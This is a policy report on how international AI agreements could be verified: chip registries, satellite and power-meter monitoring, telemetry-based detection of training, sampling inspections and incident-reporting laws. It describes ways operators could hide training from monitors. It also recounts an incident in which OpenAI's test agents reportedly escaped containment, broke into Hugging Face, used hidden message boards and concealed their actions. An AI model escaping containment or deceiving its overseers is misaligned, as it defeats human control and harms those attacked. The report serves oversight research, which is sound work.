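Records of chip sales and shipments give a good total of AI chips and a fair list of their owners, but seldom show where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located the facilities for only 15 percent. Of the other 4.5 million chips, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Customs data help to show which countries the chips went to, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database of chip imports built partly on them. Customs data do not correctly identify smuggled chips, and Epoch AI says it is uncertain how many have escaped detection.

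### How visible a training run is

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. The developer uses 100,000 H100-class chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40 percent of that in practice. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. At 1.4 kW per chip, the equipment draws 140 MW throughout.

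The chip speed is for 16-bit numbers and matches the figure in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), where 16 H100s perform 15,840 trillion operations a second, or 990 trillion each. At the 8-bit speed used for the draft treaty's figures, the run would take 15 days. The 40 percent is an assumption. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent when they estimate training costs, which would shorten the run to 23 days at the 16-bit speed.

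The power figure is also sound. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) gives the rating of an H100 server, which holds eight chips, as 10.2 kW. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, for a total of 1.45 kW per chip. In one experiment a server peaked at only 8.4 kW, which would reduce the example's 140 MW to about 120 MW. Neither total includes cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a whole facility typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, so the site would need roughly 180 MW if that equipment drew 140 MW.

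A site of that size would be hard to hide from satellites. The draft treaty requires registration above 16 such chips. Sixteen draw about 22 kW, as much as ten electric kettles, while satellite detection becomes reliable at 10 MW, about 450 times more. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need under the example's assumptions.

| H100-class chips | Power of the equipment | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
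|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kW | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could reach the draft treaty's prohibited level of compute in a month while drawing a seventh of the power at which satellites can reliably detect a cluster. Satellites alone could not enforce that limit. They would be more effective at enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP, since a cluster too small for them to detect would need most of a year or longer to reach it.

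Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart see this as a reason to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, and they expect that monitors may have to cover fairly small sites. MIRI has since simulated training spread over many small, unregistered clusters. It concluded that training a leading model this way would take tens of thousands of clusters, and that also limiting each cluster's memory would nearly double the cost. It thought missing chips, whistleblowers or inspections would probably expose such a project. The simulation extrapolates from much smaller published experiments, and MIRI had not yet published the full report when it announced the results.

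### What the chips are doing

Training and inference draw similar amounts of power, so the size of a data centre's electricity bill does not show which it is running, but the timing of its power use gives a clue. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that training keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days or months. In hourly figures, training resembles a steady industrial load, while power use for inference rises and falls with users' requests. However, data centres seldom run one job at a time, and a company could fill the quiet hours of an inference service with training.

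A meter that took more frequent power readings would help distinguish training from inference. In each step of a training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, which takes less power. This cycle makes the whole site's power consumption rise and fall about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because the mix of requests changes constantly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a sonar method for following a tone as its pitch drifts. On simulated readings, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent when the site was running inference. It needs at least two readings a second.

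They then simulated eight ways an operator might disguise the pulse. The most effective hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to get the same result.

If each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue had such a meter and ran only inference, a daily test would produce about one false alarm every ten days. The real rate would probably be higher because, as Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge, other equipment with a regular cycle can trigger the detector. They had no measurements from a real data centre and wrote their own model of inference. An alarm would also not show how large the run was or whether the developer had permission for it.

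A sensor closer to the chip can do better. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. They distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models new to the detector. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, and an improved detector caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of them.

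These results are evidence against Scher and Thiergart's 2024 view that classifying a chip's work from its power use is "likely difficult" if a state is trying to deceive the monitors. They do not refute it, because a government could cheat in ways the tests did not cover. Both methods also require the operator, honest or not, to let somebody attach a sensor inside the site and protect it from tampering.

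Even a perfect record of training runs would not fully show what AI can do. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a developer could match the 29-day run in the example with 16 MW after two years and 5 MW after three, even on the same chips. The 5 MW figure is below the satellite limit. Developers also improve finished models with further, smaller rounds of training, and by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. That extra computation before answering is inference, so a record of training runs would not include it.

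### The comparison with seismic stations

The test-ban system detects signals from the forbidden act itself, which give a suspicious government a place, a time and a reason to ask questions. A satellite can detect a data centre whatever it is computing, and data centres are legal almost everywhere. The run in the example would use about 97 gigawatt-hours, as much energy as an explosion of 84 kilotons of TNT, but would release it over a month as warm air and water vapour. A data centre of the same size answering customers' questions would release its energy in the same way.

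A developer can use a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, which lowers a training run's power draw without reducing its total compute. A satellite detection limit in megawatts therefore does not translate into a fixed limit in FLOP. Nuclear testing differs in this respect, because a tester can muffle a small explosion but cannot spread it over ten months to make it quieter.

The closest precedent for monitoring facilities from outside is the monitoring of nuclear arsenals by national technical means. Under the START treaties, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, Washington and Moscow monitored each other mainly by satellite and agreed not to interfere with each other's monitoring (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). That suited objects such as missile silos, which have one purpose and can be counted by satellite. The United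 States and China could count data centres the same way, but would need other sources to learn what happened inside them.

Governments usually keep such intelligence to themselves, and a monitoring pool could not require them to share it. But anyone can buy commercial satellite images, for about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. An international secretariat could order images of the same sites every month and send them to every member with its estimates of each site's power. The IAEA already has a team that analyses satellite images for nuclear safeguards. Of all the data proposed for an AI pool, these images are the most like seismic recordings, because the companies being monitored don't have to supply them.

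## Chip registries and training-run declarations

Satellite images can show roughly how much power a data centre can use, but the details of its chips and training runs have to come from its owner, and other governments would want a way to check them. Most proposals work much like income tax. Owners file declarations, officials compare them with figures from other sources, and auditors examine some of the records in detail. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of where AI chips are, and five include reports on how owners use them. No international registry of this kind exists.

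Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out an early and detailed scheme, and later researchers have mostly tried to repair its weak points. (Chinchilla is a language model whose training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.)

### From the factory to the audit

Put together, the proposals amount to a procedure with seven steps:

1. Manufacturers register each AI chip by its serial number when it leaves the factory. Importing countries register any chips that arrive without an entry.
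2. Owners declare where their chips are and report every sale, move and retirement.
3. Developers declare each training run above an agreed number of FLOP.
4. Data centres keep records of what their chips did.
5. Inspectors check the records of chips that they pick at random, or the chips sign the records themselves (attestation).
6. Analysts compare the declarations with other data, such as power use, sales figures and satellite images.
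7. If the figures disagree, the monitoring body asks the owner to explain and, if necessary, investigates.

Chips are easiest to register when they are made, because few companies make advanced ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of them, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Shavit proposes that monitors follow the silicon through cutting and packaging, which more companies can do, until the chip reaches its owner. If any silicon went missing on the way, the last company to hold it would be responsible.

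Once a chip is in use, there are two main ways of checking its location. Inspectors could visit, count the chips and install cameras. MIRI's *Summary* says countries could begin doing this almost immediately with current technology. A chip could also answer signals from several servers around the world. The time each answer takes limits how far the chip can be from that server, and combining these limits gives a rough position. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, but a well-equipped attacker could extract the key from today's chips and use it to send answers from somewhere else.

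### The chip balance

With a registry in place, the monitoring body could draw up a balance:

chips made = chips declared + chips retired + chips unaccounted for

Epoch AI's count of leading AI chips is a rough version of a chip registry. It covers 20.2 million chips, 4.5 million of which Epoch AI has not traced to a particular company. From this count, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

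Errors can enter every term of the balance:

- Chips made: a secret factory would add chips to the world but not to the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret factories cannot make leading AI chips today, but that simpler ones might become feasible if less powerful chips were enough to break the rules.
- Chips declared: an owner who has secretly sold some chips can go on declaring them. Two companies may also both count the same chips if a sale falls between their reporting dates.
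- Chips retired: an owner can report chips as destroyed and keep using them. Shavit proposes an investigation whenever one owner loses a large number of chips or damages them beyond recognition.

A 1 percent error in a total of 20.2 million chips could leave 202,000 unaccounted for. If those chips performed as well as the H100, they could complete the previous section's example training run of 10^26 FLOP in two weeks. A total that balances to within 1 percent is therefore weak evidence that nobody has a hidden cluster. Serial numbers would help more than totals, because an inspector could ask an owner to produce particular chips.

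Chips that companies bought before the registry began are the hardest to deal with. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme required, and that governments might not be able to find them all. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing chips to fail before other parts of enforcement as the compute threshold falls. Monitors can follow each new chip from the factory at any threshold, but a small cluster of old chips could be in almost any building.

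The location rules are also only as useful as the evidence officials have for checking compliance. Suppose a site declares 100,000 H100-class chips but has 140,000. Satellite estimates of power capacity can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4, so they would not reliably reveal the extra 40,000. An electricity meter on the site would detect them much more reliably.

### Declaring a training run

A compute threshold gives developers a simple rule about when to report. The United States had one from October 2023 to January 2025. An executive order required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and about their cybersecurity and risk-management practices, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). Other countries had no right to see the reports. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also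 make the size of a chip cluster a trigger for registration.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board observed in 2025 that rules in the EU, the United States and China included self-reporting by AI developers, and argued that this could not replace outside verification.

A registry could help check the number of chips behind a declared total, and power records could help check how long they ran. The share of top speed that the chips achieved would be easier to dispute. It was 40 percent in the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run. If the developer claims only 20 percent, the total halves, and the run falls below the old American threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as unsolved the problem of working out how efficiently a cluster should perform a given task.

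A developer could also split one long run into several short ones, each starting where the last stopped, and declare none of them. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random numbers that an inspector can reproduce. A developer who continued training an existing model would then presumably have to count the earlier training toward the total. A developer could instead rent chips from several cloud companies and stay under the threshold at each. To detect this, every cloud company would have to recognise training on its own chips and share what it found.

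A threshold of 10^26 FLOP might produce only a few declarations a year, but developers would have to keep records of every training run on a registered chip. Without those records, an inspector who finds part of a model on a chip could not tell whether it came from a large or small run.

### Checking a random sample

Inspectors could not examine millions of chips, but they could detect an undeclared training run by checking a random sample. If a fraction *f* of registered chips took part in the run and inspectors check *s* chips, the chance of finding at least one that took part is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*. Each check misses with probability 1 − *f*, and the run goes undetected only if all *s* checks miss. With *f* = 1 percent and *s* = 300, the chance of detection is about 95 percent.

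The number of checks needed to catch a run depends on its share of the registered chips. A run that uses 1 percent of them takes 300 checks to catch, whether the registry contains a hundred thousand chips or ten million. As the world's stock of chips grows, a run of a given size becomes a smaller share of it and takes more checks to catch. The table assumes a registry of ten million H100-class chips and the same 40 percent efficiency as before.

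| Chips in the undeclared run | Share of the registry | Compute after 29 days | Checks for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 percent | 10^26 FLOP | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 percent | 10^25 FLOP | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 percent | 10^24 FLOP | 30,000 |

Using fewer chips for longer does little to hide a run from sampling, which is a clear advantage over satellites. If inspectors check 300 chips every month, they make 3,000 checks during a ten-month run on 10,000 chips and still have a 95 percent chance of catching it. Shavit calculated that even a run a hundred times longer would lower the chance by less than 5 percent. However, inspectors may not catch a long run until it is nearly over.

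The calculation assumes that the registry is complete. Inspectors can only pick chips that are on the list, so if every chip in the run is missing from it, they have no chance of detecting the run, however many checks they make. The calculation also assumes that the record on every chip in the run would reveal the violation. If only half the records did, 300 checks would detect the run 78 percent of the time.

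Inspectors must also choose the chips at random, without warning, and receive the ones they chose. A clean result would then rule out large violations better than small ones. A run on 0.1 percent of the chips would still have a 74 percent chance of escaping detection in 300 checks.

### Shavit's records

Much of Shavit's scheme is meant to create records that would reveal a violation. While a chip is training a model, its memory holds part of the model's weights. At random moments, software built into the chip would copy that part and calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. The chip would store the hash where its owner could not change it, and the owner would keep the copy. The developer would also keep a transcript of the whole run, including the training data in the order it was used, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

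An inspector would check the chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering, read the hashes and ask for the matching transcripts. A computer that both sides trust would test a transcript by repeating short stretches of the training and comparing the results. The results need to match only approximately, because chips introduce small random errors. This could let a developer prove what it did without handing over its models or data.

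In Shavit's example, each chip makes a copy at random times, once every ten days on average, so about 5 percent of chips would have no copy after 30 days. This has little effect on sampling, since 300 checks would detect a run on 1 percent of the chips 94 percent of the time instead of 95.

The scheme would need about 232 inspectors if each could check 1,000 chips a year, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. This estimate uses Shavit's example of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden training run of 10^25 FLOP. Completing the run in 30 days would take about 1,300 chips, or 0.013 percent of the total. Catching it within a month with 90 percent probability would require about 232,000 checks a year.

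That estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. With 20.2 million such chips, the scheme would need about 470 inspectors. If the forbidden run were 10^24 FLOP, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the scheme would need about 4,700. The guarantee also covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a copy from the first half of a run would not show that the developer later exceeded the limit. If several companies in one country each contributed a few chips to a run, an audit of one company would probably miss it, so inspectors would have to sample all the world's chips as a single stock.

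Shavit left two large problems open. One is forgery, because researchers had already found ways to fool the existing tests for whether a developer trained a model as claimed, and a government might be willing to use more compute to forge a transcript than the original run took. The other is that nobody had a reliable way to tell training from other work on the same chips, such as climate modelling. Until someone found one, some chips would have to be exempt, and a developer could hide a run on them.

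### Less reliance on the chip

Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that most verification methods still need years of research, but that inspectors with enough access could often substitute for them. They also suggest limiting what a group of chips can do, so that monitors don't have to work out what it did. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would be enough for sending text to users but not for the constant data exchange that a large training run needs. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment.

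Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and broke the problem down into four claims that monitors would have to check:

- The declared computing took place as the owner described it.
- It complied with the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale computing.
- Nobody has a hidden cluster.

Anyone trying to cheat would exploit whichever claim is hardest to check, so even excellent records from declared data centres would be of little use if hidden clusters were easy to build.

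Baker and colleagues describe six ways of checking all four claims. Chips could record their own work, devices on the network could record data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies would provide evidence that does not depend on equipment. Baker and colleagues see these methods as backups for each other, so a cheat who defeated the chips' own security would still have to deceive the other methods.

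The main argument for separate devices is that security built into chips has a poor record. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020. Intel has reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related security technologies in 2024. A hardware flaw usually lasts for the life of the chip, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion by Baker and colleagues' figures. The test-ban system signs its data too, but CTBTO staff can also enter a station to examine the sensor. Signed records from AI chips would need similar inspections, because the owner has daily access to the chip.

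A network tap between servers could copy a random sample of the traffic, and analysts could check whether it fits the declared work. Capturing all the traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign hardware that they often package with the chips. Taps farther from the chips would capture less. If the owner encrypts the traffic, analysts would also need the key.

Power sensors would be a simpler way to check declarations. If a developer secretly used some chips for another run, its declared work would seem unusually slow or use too much electricity. But estimates of speed and electricity use have margins of error, so a small undeclared run could go undetected. Putting a sensor on every chip would require millions of devices, while one for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

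Staff might be an easier source of evidence, because large projects need many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce these numbers and that a careful government might use only a small, closely watched team. They limit their claims to computing on thousands of chips over several months, and expect a determined state could get around the technical methods until engineers make much more progress.

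*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, lists two difficulties that any of these methods would face. More transparency can weaken security, and a negative claim is harder to prove than a positive one. A developer can prove that it trained a particular model by producing the records, but to prove that it did not train another, it has to account for nearly all the time on all its chips. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the Oxford proposal includes a chip registry, inspections of chip factories and cryptographic proof of training, but no general reporting of compute use.

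The newest of these papers is the Safe AI Forum's *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026). It starts from goals that the two countries might share and examines how to turn them into claims that can be checked. It treats oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Going by the names, inspections would belong to the first, re-running a training segment to the second, and monitoring equipment in data centres to the third. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms are at different stages of development, and that finding ones both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

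Engineers need to know which claims governments care about before they can finish verification tools. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, which is developing such tools, explains that some work for several rules and others for only one, and asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most. Its two examples of such claims are that a data centre is running a particular model that has passed certain tests, and that training is following an agreed set of code and data.

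The table shows how far each mechanism had come by the end of 2026.

| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers on AI chips | Exist |
| International registry of chips and their locations | Proposed |
| Declarations of large training runs | Have existed within countries; proposed internationally |
| Visits to count chips | Proposed for AI; established in nuclear arms control |
| Remote location checks that a state could not fake | Proposed |
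| Approved-software checks and protected computing on chips | Exist, but probably not secure against a state |
| Signed certificates of what a chip computed | Limited prototype |
| Random copies of model weights | Proposed |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Prototype, with known ways to cheat |
| Network taps and power sensors that account for all computing | Proposed |
| Telling training from other work by a chip's own readings | Prototype |
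| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Established in other fields; proposed for AI agreements |

Some of the pieces have already worked together on a small scale. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy software developer OpenMined that used protected computing on chips to allow confidential safety tests of a model. The pilot did not try to establish whether the model's developer had trained another one.

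### Chip telemetry as a first common measurement

One recent proposal would begin with readings that Nvidia's data-centre chips already report through standard software, including power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their program used these readings to distinguish training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It needed no access to the model, data or code, and it did not slow the chips down.

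The result holds only if the readings are genuine. An owner who controls the software can change the readings before anyone else sees them, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that the hardware prevents tampering, which would require further engineering. Their program was also less accurate on the best-disguised training. Their largest test machines had eight chips, so the results do not show how well the method would work across a whole data centre. In the main test, the program wrongly identified about 3 percent of other work as training. If that rate applied to each chip separately, checking 10,000 chips once while they ran only inference would produce about 300 false alarms.

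The proposed system would start with publicly funded computing centres, which can share more than companies because they have fewer secrets to protect. The centres would publish their chips' readings in a common format, labelled by whether the chips were training a model, running one or doing something else. Researchers everywhere could use the data to develop detection methods and try to defeat them, and could later add power-meter readings, network-tap data and signed records. One candidate is Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, where Swiss researchers are developing the open model Apertus.

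Volunteers are not the developers whom other governments worry about, and a company could publish harmless readings and then argue that it needed no further inspection. These are good reasons not to treat the collection as evidence that anyone is keeping a treaty. It would be more useful for calibration, because a detection method needs examples of known work before anyone can trust it on unknown work.

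## Incident reports and how states could share them

Governments are closer to sharing data on AI incidents than on chips or training runs. An international organisation publishes a list of AI incidents, and volunteers keep another. Laws in the European Union and California require some developers to report serious events, and the United States and China have agreed to warn each other about such events.

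These arrangements grew up separately. To combine them in a monitoring pool, governments would have to agree on:

- a definition of an incident, including whether a near miss counts
- a severity threshold above which reporting is compulsory
- the fields that every report contains
- a deadline, and the event that starts the clock
- who files: the developer, the company using the system, the victim, or anyone
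- a route from the company to a government, and from there to the pool
- a rule for recognising that several reports describe one event

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. It also covers enforcement, the anonymity of reporters and what happens after a report arrives.

### Two public records

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has done much of the work on definitions and reporting fields. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. An AI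 agent leaving its test environment without causing harm would therefore be a hazard at most.

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) proposed a standard form for reports. They collected 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, one of them a portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. Severity has five levels, from hazard to disaster. The date, the country, the name of the system and the company behind it are optional.

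Optional fields make a report easier to file, but a database manager needs those four facts most to tell whether two reports describe the same event. The framework by Perset and colleagues lets countries make more fields compulsory. It sets a format for data and does not replace national rules or oblige anyone to report.

The OECD's public monitor still depends on news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service that processes over 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of stories about AI. Language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, then write the titles and summaries. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. The OECD was developing a way for people to submit reports directly, but in November 2026 the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* was still labelled an "automated media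 discourse monitor" and held about 19,000 entries.

Many of these would be little use to a government looking for dangerous failures. The entries for 12 November include an Israeli company's new missile, a German start-up's $30 million funding round and a US central banker's warning about jobs, all classified as hazards. Two entries cover the same suspected cheating with smart glasses in a South Korean tax accountants' exam. The monitor is better suited to measuring press attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses it this way, tracking coverage of 14 themes over time.

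The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on human editors, including volunteers. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the database's definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". The database therefore counts near misses that the OECD would class as hazards. If one country used the database's definition and another used the OECD's, they would report different numbers of incidents even if the same things happened in both.

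Human review is slower. The database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, or about 1.6 a day, according to Atherton (2026), one of its editors. The OECD gives figures of both 10 and 30 a day for its own monitor. Some of the 148 incidents happened much earlier, so a cluster of new entries may only mean that an editor worked through a backlog. Atherton has also said it can be hard to establish the order of events, who deployed a system and who was harmed.

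Both records have a gap that better editing cannot fill. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that public data omit the material most useful for explaining an agent's behaviour, such as its browser history or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). Companies hold this material and may have good reasons to keep it private. A pool that needs it would have to get it through legal duties or agreements with them.

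### What the laws require

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, must report serious incidents to the national authority that enforces product safety rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report them to the European Commission's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires incident reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty.

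| Duty | First recipient | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | National authority | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Main high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
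| New York, RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The EU comes closest to having a route for incident reports to pass from companies to states and then into a shared international pool. A national authority that receives a report on a high-risk system must notify the Commission immediately. The AI Act also allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have confidentiality agreements.

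California's emergency office may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments. It also exempts the reports from public-records requests, so other countries can expect to see only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. A report from California or New York would presumably have to reach a foreign government through the federal government. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin note in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that no federal rule requires AI developers to report safety incidents, and that a voluntary accord AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no deadline for telling regulators.

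The thresholds in these laws are another obstacle. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed an eight-step test to determine whether an incident needs international coordination, merits sharing information, or needs neither. They applied it to ten cases and found that five needed coordination, two merited sharing information and three needed neither. Working through these cases, they identified several ways existing rules are likely to miss incidents.

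The EU Act and SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, for example, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The developer may detect the theft but cannot see what the thief does with the weights. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would likewise require immediate escalation for a short list of events: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of weights, and loss of control by the developer.

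Thresholds can also be too vague or too high. The EU Act refers to "serious harm" to health without specifying how developers should measure it. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, which leaves out many severe events. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach in the EU's rules for financial firms, which combine several lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours, or effects in at least two member states.

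Some harms have no starting date to report. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies report abnormal changes in the rate of such harms, as banks do with fraud losses. Their tests give a useful list of gaps but no estimate of how many incidents would be missed, because the same team designed the criteria, chose the ten cases and judged the results.

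### Following one attack through the records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face and OpenAI learned different things about the break-in at different times, so each could have reported different information.

| Date in 2026 | What became known | Report that someone could have filed |
|---|---|---|
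| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent | Victim's report, with the system and developer unknown |
| 20 July | OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents | Developer's first report, naming the models |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly identified the agents as its own | Correction to the victim's report |
| By 28 July | News stories described a second affected company's customer | Addition from the developer; report from the second company |
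| 26 August | OpenAI published a detailed account | Full report on causes and remedies |

According to the software company ElcomSoft, Hugging Face did not know on 16 July which model was driving the agent or who was operating it. It could still have completed all seven mandatory fields of the OECD form. If the form had required a developer's name, Hugging Face could not have filed a report that early. A sensible compromise would be to require the field but accept "unknown", and require an update once the developer is known.

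The AI laws put their duties on developers, so they did not require Hugging Face to report. But California's system accepts reports from the public, which need little more than a date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether the developer was using the model internally. Hugging Face could have filed one on 16 July, although it could not yet have shown that a model covered by the law was responsible.

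If OpenAI's duty to report began on 20 July, New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July, had it applied. The EU code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches would have expired on 25 July, and California's 15-day limit on 4 August. OpenAI publicly identified itself before any of these dates. The deadlines would have mattered more if the victim had said nothing and OpenAI had preferred to keep quiet.

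Whether the attack met the legal thresholds is also debatable. Nobody died, and there is no sign of $1 billion in damage. One trigger in SB 53 applies even without confirmed harm, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. dpa-AFX reports that the agents used hidden message boards and tried to conceal what they were doing, which might qualify. But the clause also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe and excludes evaluations designed to provoke such deception, so a company could dispute that it applies. The developer's loss of control would be enough under the test by Gomez and colleagues.

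If a reporting deadline starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident, the developer has little reason to look harder for problems. OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). A pool relying on OpenAI alone would have had no information about the hack until at least a week after it ended. The test-ban network's International Data Centre produces its first list of events within hours, without waiting for a report from whoever caused them.

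The public databases then recorded the attack in different ways. The AI Incident Database has one record with 12 reports and the companies' responses attached. Its editors inferred the date, 11 July, from Hugging Face's statement. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) dates the attack to 9 to 13 July, based on about 17,600 agent actions that Hugging Face recovered.

The OECD monitor has at least six entries that mention the attack, dated from 21 July to 6 September. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, while its *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates it to 22 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed it. A government that counted entries would think there had been several attacks.

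One cause of the duplicates is probably the monitor's four-day window. The OECD explains that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event, and coverage of this attack continued for weeks as new facts emerged. Another check, in which a language model compares each new entry with the ten most similar ones, should have caught the duplicates but evidently did not.

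The monitor also writes each summary when it adds the entry. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) says that no customer data was stolen. By August, Dubach reported that the agents had reached five customer datasets. That may not amount to theft, but it is more serious than the original summary suggests. In a shared pool, each event would need one permanent number, and later filings would have to cite it and correct the earlier ones.

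Merging reports can also combine incidents that should be counted separately. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) covers Hugging Face and a German programming site in one entry. These are two events when counting victims, but it may make sense to group them when looking for the cause. A pool could keep separate records and link them, much as the EU requires financial firms to group incidents that share a root cause.

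### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, published an open letter calling for such reporting to be international. The letter has 463 signatories from 34 countries, according to dpa-AFX. The signatories want organisations to keep AI models with hacking abilities off outside networks by default until there are safer ways to connect them. They also call for an international body that would set standards for containment (keeping a model inside the environment its developers allow) and record containment failures. Organisations would have to report security incidents involving such failures to the body, which would eventually make the incidents public.

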